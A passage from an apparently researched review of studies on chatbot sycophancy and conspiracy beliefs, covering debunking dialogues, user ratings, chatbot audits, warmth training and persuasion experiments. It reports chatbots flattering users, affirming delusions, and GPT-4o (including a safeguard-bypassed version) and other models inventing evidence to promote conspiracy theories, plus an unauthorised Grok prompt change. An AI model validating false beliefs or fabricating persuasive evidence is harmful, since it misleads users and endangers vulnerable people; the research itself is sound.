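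The experiment also suggests that people don't always mind correction. The correcting chatbot contradicted participants in a friendly way and was rated as enjoyable as the other one, whereas people disliked the blunter objective version of GPT-5.4-mini. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for either chatbot. Unlike someone defending his behaviour in a quarrel, the students also had a reason to welcome correction, because they wanted to succeed at a task.

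Half of the students recalled ordinary chatbots changing their answers to agree with them. Some had learned to distrust a cheerful tone, and one told Bo and colleagues, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". Another preferred honesty to validation and had changed ChatGPT's settings to reflect that, but felt that it kept validating anyway.

### Users who object

Complaints like these are common among people who do notice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between July and December 2025. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it would praise them. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or asked it in different ways to see whether the answer changed.

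Users responded to ChatGPT's agreeableness in different ways. Roughly 8% of the discussion concerned prompts or settings meant to reduce it. One user stopped asking questions that hinted at the answer they hoped for, and some skipped past the compliments. Another, who didn't want a chatbot that always agreed, moved to Grok and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude.

Other users valued the agreement, particularly people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.5% was negative. They counted words on standard lists, a crude method because a cheerful word in a comment may refer to something else. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit also aren't typical users, and those who never notice sycophancy have no reason to complain about it. The figures therefore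 show that users who discuss the subject are divided, but not how many users object.

Many of the objections were to praise, such as an answer that opened by calling the question beautiful. A chatbot could drop the praise and still accept a false premise, so the complaints might stop while the validation of conspiracy beliefs continued.

### Agreement or feeling understood

People who most often chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than others to say that it understood them. But a chatbot can show that it understands the man's worry and still correct him. If people mainly want to feel understood, such an answer could satisfy them without validating the theory.

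The evidence so far doesn't settle this. In the three-chatbot experiment, the researchers changed how the chatbot treated the user's views but kept the instructions on tone the same, so agreement seems to have produced at least part of the feeling of being understood. That makes sense, since someone who agrees with you has evidently followed your argument. But none of the chatbots was told to show understanding while disagreeing, so people couldn't choose that combination.

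The tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues partly separates agreement from attention, because some participants read a warm reply that criticised them. The warmth didn't make up for the criticism. However, warmth in this experiment meant informality, emotion and a sense of personal connection, and a reply can have all of these while missing the person's point. The researchers also found that agreeing replies were less likely to consider the other person in the conflict. Part of their appeal may therefore have been that they focused on the user's side, which is a form of attention as well as agreement.

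It should be easier for a chatbot to show understanding without agreeing when a user brings up a conspiracy theory than when he describes a quarrel. If he asks whether he was right to be angry, showing that you understand his anger comes close to approving of it. But a chatbot can show that it understands why someone distrusts the government without endorsing any claim about aircraft. Research on people with conspiracy beliefs would have to test whether they feel understood by an answer that rejects their theory.

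### From one session to three weeks

Most of these results come from a single session. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return, and the people who chose between three chatbots had exchanged only a few messages with each. The GPT-4o update did well in its trial but badly after its release, so results like these may not predict what people prefer over longer use.

The three-chatbot experiment was the longest test here, at three weeks. Researchers randomly gave 1,364 people an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support might do harm.

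Throughout the three weeks, the affirming chatbot's users felt more understood than the other users, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Their sense of being understood grew over time, although the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, while their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, they were also 0.37 points closer on a seven-point scale to preferring their chatbot over friends and family for personal advice. Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of that difference, but feeling more certain didn't account for it.

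This weakens the idea that people enjoy agreement at first but soon find it irritating. It may not contradict the complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, because people may tire of praise long before they tire of agreement. Three weeks is also a short time. Somebody might use a chatbot for months or years, which is long enough to see the consequences of bad advice, although a person who only asks about chemtrails may never see any.

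The experiment also didn't test whether people would stay with a chatbot by choice. The researchers paid participants, with a $10 bonus for finishing, and participants couldn't switch to another version. About 16% of those with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 conversations, and this rate didn't differ significantly between the affirming, neutral and challenging versions. Outside the experiment, a user who dislikes being contradicted can open a different app without giving up a payment.

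## Do people with conspiracy beliefs want confirmation?

Most people seem to like a chatbot that takes their side, at least in a quarrel or a personal decision. People with conspiracy beliefs might like it even more. Many psychologists think such beliefs satisfy a need, such as the need for control, certainty, security or feeling different from everybody else. If so, someone who half believes in chemtrails would lose something by giving up the theory. They would look for flaws in any evidence against it, and a chatbot that corrected them would annoy them without changing their mind.

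According to this motivational account, believers want their theory to be true and therefore discount evidence against it. Researchers have tested the second claim on several thousand believers, and the results count against it. The first claim is harder to test but matters more here, because a company gains little by offering believers agreement they don't want.

### Eight minutes with a chatbot

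The main challenge to the motivational account is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Believers often know many supposed facts about their theory, and a standard rebuttal may not address the ones that convinced them.

In their experiments, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model, instructed to persuade them out of the theory, then answered their specific reasons over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. One participant believed that Princess Diana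 died in a plot to let Prince Charles remarry. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the chatbot pointed out that Charles didn't remarry until eight years later.

In two experiments, belief fell further among people who heard the counter-arguments than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first and 12.3 points in the second. Belief fell by about a fifth in both. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, their belief hadn't detectably recovered. The conversations reduced belief in all but one of the twelve common types of theory, including chemtrails, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

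Most people still believed their theory afterwards. Someone who started at 75 would typically have finished at about 60, and only 27.4% of those who heard the counter-arguments in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, argues in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that the needs behind the beliefs remain, and compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves you hungry. But if the needs were that strong, people's belief in their theory should have risen again, or they should have taken up another. Their belief didn't rise again within two months, and right after the conversation their average belief in 15 well-known theories had fallen by about three points.

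The motivational account fits better for participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. The effect among them was only about 6 points, though the estimate is imprecise. They may have been protecting a belief they needed, but they may also have known more about the subject and so had more reasons left after three rounds. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are another hard case because they are deeply tied to religious, ethnic and ideological identities. But *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports that short conversations reduced belief in these theories too.

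### Facts or friendliness

Participants might have been persuaded by something other than the evidence. Perhaps they trusted a machine that seemed neutral, or enjoyed talking to a patient listener who didn't mock them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested such possibilities in two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

Researchers warned some participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and told others to expect a debate. They instructed some chatbots to inform people without trying to persuade them, and others to keep their answers short. In the second experiment, some people got a single tailored message instead of a conversation. None of these changes reduced the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs by much. The effect shrank substantially only when the chatbot was instructed to persuade without evidence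 or reasoning, although it still told people their theory was false.

The warning result is particularly hard to reconcile with the motivational account. People determined to keep a belief should be able to resist when they know it will be challenged, yet the conversation still worked on people who were warned.

The experiments also provide evidence on whether believers need to feel understood. The researchers had language models classify what the chatbots said, and larger falls in belief were associated more with factual argument than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. Participants' own explanations were consistent with this. But this is evidence about what persuades people, which may differ from what they enjoy. A list of facts could persuade a believer who would still prefer to talk to somebody sympathetic.

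People who are open to evidence can also be persuaded by bad arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed could raise belief as effectively as it could lower it. The man might accept a correction from one chatbot and later accept a validating answer from another.

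### Theories a few days old

A chatbot arguing against the chemtrails theory can draw on years of rebuttals, but in the days after a shooting it may have almost none. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments soon after two shootings. One involved 472 people with conspiracy beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and the other involved 1,042 people with conspiracy beliefs about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

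The researchers randomly divided the believers into three groups. One group discussed their theory with a chatbot that argued against it, another read a fact sheet about the event, and a control group talked to the chatbot about something else. New Atlas reports that the chatbot ran on versions of Google's Gemini and that the fact sheet had 15 items with citations. The table gives the effect of the debunking conversation in points on a 100-point scale. Differences marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

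| Belief | Trump: against control | Trump: against fact sheet | Kirk: against control | Kirk: against fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| There are hidden factors behind the event | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

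These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 experiments, but the fact sheet did much less, lowering belief in people's own theories by only 1.0 to 1.4 points compared with the control group. This is probably because a general list misses the particular thing that made somebody suspect a plot. The motivational account could also explain why believers kept their theory with the facts in front of them, but if it were right, similar people should have resisted the chatbot too.

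At the time of the Trump experiment, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives. The chatbot relied less on facts and logic than chatbots had with older theories. It more often urged caution, recommended credible sources and asked people questions such as what evidence would challenge their suspicions. Believers still shifted their views, so they don't seem to need an overwhelming rebuttal to reconsider.

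The evidence that these conversations affected later beliefs is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, another gunman hid on his property. The odds of thinking that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people were about half as high among people who had taken part in the debunking conversation as among the others. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, 872 returning participants answered questions about an attack on a Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in Michigan. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to their answers about the attack, but belief in conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group. This 3.3-point difference was barely statistically significant. Costello and colleagues, who hadn't preregistered the Trump study, call the evidence for carry-over suggestive.

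### The most conspiracy-minded

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tried a gentler approach. In street epistemology, one person asks another how they arrived at a belief and how reliable their method was, without arguing against it. Their chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and then what reservations they had. Other participants wrote down either their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot.

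Belief fell on average in all three groups, and the chatbot did no better than the writing tasks. But none of the exercises significantly changed belief among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events. Belief also didn't change significantly among people who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that these people were mostly expressing confidence that they were already right.

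The average reductions are less certain than those in the experiments with control groups, because every participant did one of the exercises. The researchers had also selected people for their high ratings, which tend to fall a little the second time even without an exercise. Ratings of ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell about as much when people wrote down their reservations, so conspiracy beliefs were at least no harder to change.

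In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, even people in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief moved by about 9 points. The two studies measured general conspiracy belief differently, but the gap may also be due to what was said in the conversations, since the street epistemologist offered no facts. Asking a committed believer about his doubts won't achieve much if he has none, but a fact he has never heard gives him something to think about.

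### A chatbot with both sides

Changes in belief don't show whether people liked the chatbot that caused them. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinions of a chatbot, though this one didn't argue with them. It displayed eight headlines about climate change, four mainstream and four "alternative", and summarised the articles participants picked. They had to read at least four.

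People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than people with weak ones did, and were keener to use one like it again. The researchers had at first expected the strong believers to trust it less. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Study | Group | People | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs in general | Strong believers | 84 | 5.48 | 5.86 |
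| | Weak believers | 93 | 4.39 | 4.05 |
| Conspiracy beliefs about climate change | Strong believers | 23 | 5.54 | 6.09 |
| | Weak believers | 35 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

In the first study, 184 of the 337 articles the strong believers opened were mainstream, about the same share as in the other group, even though they could have read only alternative ones. This may be weaker evidence against a strong wish for confirmation than it looks, because these people believed in conspiracies in general and accepted human-caused climate change about as much as the other group did, so the mainstream articles may not have contradicted them. They also spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles, in one case 13 seconds compared with 30, but on only one of the alternative articles.

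The second study would have been a better test because its strong believers did hold conspiracy beliefs about climate change. But a technical fault prevented the researchers from comparing what the two groups read.

Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers find mainstream coverage one-sided and value a source that includes other views. If so, they may have liked the chatbot because it took their side more than they were used to. The ratings therefore can't predict how believers would judge a chatbot that told them they were wrong. The researchers also excluded anyone who read fewer than four articles or spent less than 20 seconds on the chatbot, so the averages omit people who quickly lost patience with it.

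### Open to correction or looking for it

The most serious objection to all these studies is that researchers recruited the believers, paid them and assigned them a chatbot. The studies show that believers can change their minds when given a correction, but not that they would look for one. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the dialogue experiments, makes this distinction in Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, saying that people may not be motivated to search for evidence against their beliefs but wouldn't necessarily ignore it.

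The difference can be large. Suppose a chatbot lowers belief by 15 points in every believer who talks to it, but only 50 out of 1,000 believers choose to. Average belief among the thousand then falls by 0.75 points. Those 50 are also likely to have had doubts already.

The studies may also have missed the most distrustful believers, who are unlikely to sign up to discuss their views with university researchers. In the 2024 experiments, people with more trust in institutions and in AI changed their minds more, but the estimated effect was still between 7 and 14 points for people with minimal trust in AI. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that participants who described a conspiracy belief trusted AI about as much as those who didn't.

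Williams's theory of rationalizations strengthens the objection. It predicts that people who want to hold a belief will still become less confident in it when a chatbot refutes their reasons, as the participants did. People who wanted to keep their belief would therefore avoid such chatbots, and the experiments didn't let participants do that. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that believers can't respond to facts, but they largely don't test whether believers want confirmation.

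Still, people can fail to look for a correction without wanting to avoid it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovenian version of an article for MIT Technology Review, that many believers are fairly reasonable but misinformed. Some claims take specialised knowledge to answer. People who think the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a plot often say that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agreed, but explained that it burns hot enough to more than halve the steel's strength. Few people would know to look that up, even if they wanted a correction.

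People's unwillingness to seek correction is a bigger problem for a chatbot built for debunking than for a general one. Someone who believes in chemtrails may never visit a website that offers to talk them out of it. But if they already use ChatGPT for spreadsheets and ask it about chemtrails, it can correct them even though they weren't looking for a correction. The company cares about whether they then keep using ChatGPT. The dialogue experiments can't settle this, because they mainly measured belief.

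### What believers do unprompted

None of these experiments recorded which chatbots believers use on their own, or how they word their questions. News reports offer some indirect evidence, but it is about influencers and the general public.

DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa* reports in Romanian on research by NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of information sources. NewsGuard found that conservative American influencers were posting answers from Uncensored AI, a chatbot that promotes itself as unfiltered. One influencer asked it, "Who do you think killed Charlie Kirk?" and shared a screenshot of its reply, which blamed Israeli intelligence, although no evidence supports this. The question was open-ended, so if the screenshot shows the whole exchange, the choice of chatbot mattered more than leading wording. But three of these influencers have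 a combined 3.4 million followers on X, and they may have wanted something to show an audience more than confirmation for themselves.

Other people turn to chatbots to find out what is true. After Kirk's killing, social media users asked them for reliable updates and got contradictory or inaccurate answers, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Undark's *Could AI Help Curb Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (2024) mentions that users of a Brazilian WhatsApp chatbot, which gave out facts about Covid-19, asked it to check possible fake news. It is unclear how many of these people believed the stories they asked about. A convinced believer might ask a chatbot to check his theory because he expects it to prove him right, so the request alone doesn't show that he would welcome a correction.

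## Does the same question get different answers from differently built chatbots?

Nobody has recorded which chatbots people with conspiracy beliefs choose when no researcher is involved. The effect of a chatbot's design is easier to test, because a researcher can send the same message to several chatbots. The user's wishes and wording then stay fixed, so any consistent difference between the answers comes from how the companies built their products.

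The design view predicts that differently built chatbots will give very different answers to the same question. If leading questions and ordinary model behaviour were enough to make a chatbot validate a conspiracy belief, the same questions should have that effect on most chatbots, because their models were trained on much the same text.

### Seven chatbots and nine theories

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) put scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories to seven chatbots in late 2024. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and xAI's Grok-2 Mini in both its ordinary form and its "Fun Mode", a persona that described itself as edgy. Five of the theories were old and thoroughly debunked: chemtrails, the Kennedy assassination, the attacks of 11 September 2001, Barack Obama's birthplace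 and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. The other four were in the news at the time, including a claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton.

The researchers asked between 5 and 15 questions about each theory, posing as someone casually curious after seeing a meme. They started a new chat for every theory and gave the chatbots no special instructions. They coded each answer for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts, presented both sides as equal or encouraged the user to look into the theory further. One answer could have several features.

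All the chatbots tended to counter the theories with facts, but to very different degrees. Perplexity did so most consistently and also pointed users to reliable sources. Gemini avoided the subject in 36 of its answers, mostly on politics, with a stock reply suggesting a Google search. That reply neither validates nor corrects the theory, and FitzGerald and colleagues worry that a dissatisfied user might ask Grok instead.

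Grok's answers were more favourable to conspiracy theories. Its ordinary version often gave the facts and then presented the conspiracy theory as another perspective to explore. Fun Mode did this more consistently and added jokes. When the researchers asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it replied that there was "evidence of smoke", which might mean fire or burnt toast, and that the truth remained elusive. It also directed people who asked about 11 September to websites that dispute the official account.

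Comparing the two Groks is more informative than comparing companies. Both were versions of Grok-2 Mini, and after xAI removed the Fun Mode switch in December 2024, users could still turn it on by typing a request. This suggests that Fun Mode was a set of instructions to the same model, though the researchers couldn't inspect either version. If so, a change of persona was enough to make the chatbot more welcoming to conspiracy theories, much as Naveed and Fain's system prompts changed how often GPT-5.4-mini accepted users' assumptions.

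Leading questions made little difference. One of them, "Why are chemtrails so harmful?", is close to what the man asks. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of their answers to leading questions and were non-committal in 14%, compared with 73% and 18% for neutral questions. Perhaps a false premise is easier to spot when the user states it, whereas "What are chemtrails?" can be answered with a description. The neutral and leading questions weren't exact pairs, so the five-point gap may mean nothing. But the result counts against the idea that a leading question is enough to get validation, at least in the first answer. The researchers asked no follow-up questions, and they accept that a persistent user might have got more validation.

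The answers also depended on the theory. The chatbots gave far more both-sides answers about Kennedy's death than about the other theories, which is partly reasonable, since some questions about it are still open. They most often expressed explicit disapproval when asked about the Great Replacement and about Haitian immigrants eating pets. When a question falsely linked Israel to the 11 September attacks, even Fun Mode didn't offer both sides.

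FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies add safeguards selectively, mainly against answers that would look racist and on subjects of national trauma. They had no access to the companies' training or policies, and the differences could also come from how the training data covers each topic. That would not easily explain the Israel result, because plenty of published evidence also refutes the other theories about 11 September, and Fun Mode played along with some of those. But the Israel result rests on a handful of questions.

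### Newer chatbots

All seven products have since changed or disappeared, so the audit's ranking doesn't show what the man would hear today. Newer chatbots generally seem better at rejecting specific false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote queries based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the claims, and they repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

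State propaganda can include conspiracy theories, but a false claim about a battle need not involve a secret plot. The summaries' poor results are still relevant because search summaries and chatbots both use a language model to answer the user. The difference between them probably comes from what the companies built around the models, such as how they select sources and how much space they allow for a correction.

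Differences between recent models are much larger in long conversations about delusions. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 with an invented user who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, the user begins with harmless curiosity about eccentric ideas, and the chatbot's validation helps him go further. The Insider's *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре* reports that every model received the same history of 116 messages, followed by 16 test prompts on subjects such as suicide and cutting off relatives.

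GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini accepted the user's delusion that the world was a simulation. GPT-4o mostly confirmed what the user believed, while Grok added to it. Gemini tried to talk the user out of dangerous actions, but argued as if the story were true. Claude and GPT-5.2 kept interrupting the story and advised the user to seek professional help.

The researchers also varied how much of the conversation history each model saw. Seeing more of the same messages made the three validating models worse but made Claude and GPT-5.2 firmer, which counts against the view that long conversations naturally wear down a model's resistance. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both come from OpenAI, so a single company produced both kinds of behaviour. Nicholls told Futurism that reinforcing delusions is "a preventable alignment failure".

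That conclusion seems right for this test, but the test has only one invented user. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviews earlier tests of delusional conversations and finds that none, including this one, used real exchanges between people and chatbots. The fixed history is also artificial, because it made Claude continue a conversation in which a chatbot had already agreed with the user many times. A real conversation with Claude might never have reached that point, so the test may understate how far the products differ in practice. A chatbot that recognises signs of illness may not treat a calm question about chemtrails with the same care.

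Most such comparisons also call for caution because researchers usually reach a model through its API, a connection for software developers, which can bypass the system prompt, memory and other features that the company adds to its own app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each, covering delusional and conspiratorial thinking, that were designed to compare the API with the chat interface. Its premise is that tests almost never use the chat interfaces people use in real life. If the two give different answers, a test through the API may make the app look better or worse than it is.

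### Retraining a model to be warm

ChatGPT and Grok differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which design choice matters. To find out, researchers have to change one thing about a model, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did with friendliness in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The Oxford researchers started with 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite every answer to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained GPT-4o and four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to imitate the rewritten answers. At this stage, no rater compared answers and no score rewarded approval, so any increase in sycophancy couldn't have come from new feedback.

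The researchers gave each model's original and warm versions the same questions. Three of the tests, with 500 questions each, covered trivia, common falsehoods and medical knowledge. The fourth, with 125 questions, measured whether a model would promote conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. Warm models made more errors on all four. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original models made few errors on disinformation, so the rise there was among the largest in relative terms. On their web page about the study, the researchers mention warm models that cast doubt on the Apollo moon landings and on what happened to Hitler.

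The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four tests is below 10. The table shows that the gap grew when the researchers added a sentence about the user to the same questions.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion (average of happiness, sadness and anger) | 8.9 |
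| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness made the biggest difference of any single cue, while anger and happiness made no clear difference by themselves. In the paper's example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely replies that it is a sphere, whereas the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees with him. Similarly, a user asking about chemtrails might get a worse answer if he mentioned that the subject was making him miserable.

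Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which counts against a general loss of ability, although the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so training had not weakened their safeguards across the board. Their answers were shorter, which could have left less room for corrections, but controlling for length only reduced the average rise from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

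The most convincing check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining itself didn't cause the errors. Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar effect to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

The researchers' definition of warmth is open to question because it includes "validating language" as well as sympathy and an informal style. GPT-4o was supposed to leave the content of the messages unchanged, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50, but phrases such as "you're right to wonder" could still have taught the models to start by agreeing and then keep agreeing. A company could try to train its chatbot on examples that kindly contradict the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such examples could come from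 skilled therapists, but say it is an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

They also don't claim that the effect is as large in real products, whose training may be more sophisticated. But its existence matters more here than its size, because a company that only wanted a friendlier chatbot could get one that validates more conspiracy theories, even without collecting any user ratings.

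### Telling a chatbot which side to take

Most audits examine only the chatbot's answers, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also measured how the answers affected readers. The paper is a revised and enlarged version of their GPT-4o paper mentioned earlier and covers four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it.

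The first three experiments each used a different version of GPT-4o. The researchers bypassed the safeguards of the first version, left the second in its standard form, and told the third to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The prompts for the first two allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
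|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards bypassed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the chatbot was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the standard version supplied invented evidence for it.

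These changes were surprisingly easy to undo. The researchers told everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot that it had probably misled them, and had another chatbot correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The chemtrails participant's belief ended at 10%. However, people had heard the false claims only minutes earlier, and in ordinary life no one routinely corrects what a validating chatbot says.

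Large changes of mind were also more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for their theory. The chatbot that argued for the theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

### How people rated the two sides

The same paper gives the most direct evidence so far on whether people prefer a chatbot that supports a conspiracy theory. In the first two experiments, participants rated the promoting chatbot better than the debunking one on most measures. The table shows the averages from the first experiment.

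| Rating | Promoting the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial or collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased or biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The difference on bias is small enough to be due to chance. People's trust in AI rose after both conversations, but slightly more after one with the promoting chatbot. This supports the view that people prefer chatbots that validate their beliefs, and the evidence is about conspiracy theories, unlike the research on quarrels and policy. A company that trained its model on these ratings would push it towards promoting conspiracy theories.

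These ratings are weaker evidence that people wanted to be told they were right. The participants were undecided, and the largest gap in scores was for information they hadn't heard before. Costello and colleagues suggest that this gap arose because a case for a conspiracy theory may be more novel than the case against it, and that the debunking chatbot seemed more adversarial because it challenged theories people had found partly credible. Like the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, this one had no neutral version, so people may only have been penalising opposition.

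The ratings also conflict with the paper's pooled analysis, which covers all four experiments but includes only conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions. In that analysis, the debunking side scored slightly higher on a combined measure. The first two experiments probably deserve more weight because they agree with each other and with the paper's abstract, but the preference for the promoting chatbot is less certain than the individual scores suggest.

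### Four models with the same orders

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave identical prompts to models from four companies and again allowed them to invent evidence. The results below are from conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
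| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually did not follow its instructions to argue for the user's theory. It argued against it in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in 15.6%, so users came away believing the theory less. GPT-4o, an older model also made by OpenAI, had complied almost every time.

Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, yet belief rose at least as much, so the number of false claims is a poor guide to how persuasive a validating answer is. Claude had also been one of the two safer models in the test of delusions by Nicholls and colleagues, although that test used the earlier Opus 4.5. Evidently, a model can be good at resisting either a user's delusion or a developer's instruction to mislead without being good at both.

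Somebody who builds a chatbot on top of the models behind ChatGPT or Claude can write a system prompt telling it to make the best possible case for chemtrails. Whether the model follows that prompt depends on which company trained it. An ordinary user who opens ChatGPT or Claude doesn't get such a prompt.

### One added instruction

GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to be accurate, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of those conversations. This often happened because it began to list facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the conversations where it failed, belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as the standard version had. The instruction didn't detectably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

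Accuracy alone wasn't a complete remedy, though. In each of the first three experiments, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory. A chatbot told to state only truths can still choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that makes them harmless, as the invented chatbot did with its five true facts about cloud seeding.

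Georgia Tech researchers cited by Lee found that, in simulated conversations, instructing a chatbot not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user cut affirmations of delusional beliefs by almost three quarters.

That is a large effect for one instruction, which changes nothing about the simulated user. It should carry over reasonably well to chemtrails, where the model can already produce the rebuttals. It might do less for an obscure theory that the model can't identify as false, because the model's agreement then wouldn't be mere sycophancy.

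Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate safeguard. They built simulated users from people's Reddit posting histories and had them talk to models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, while a program scored how much delusion-related language each simulated user produced. When the researchers gave the models the current score, the simulated users produced substantially less of this language. A company could presumably build something similar for conspiracy beliefs, but those would be harder to score from wording alone, because a person who believes in chemtrails may otherwise write like anyone else.

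### Grok and "white genocide"

An instruction can also work in the opposite direction. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. FitzGerald and colleagues note that it did so even when the question was harmless and unrelated. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic.

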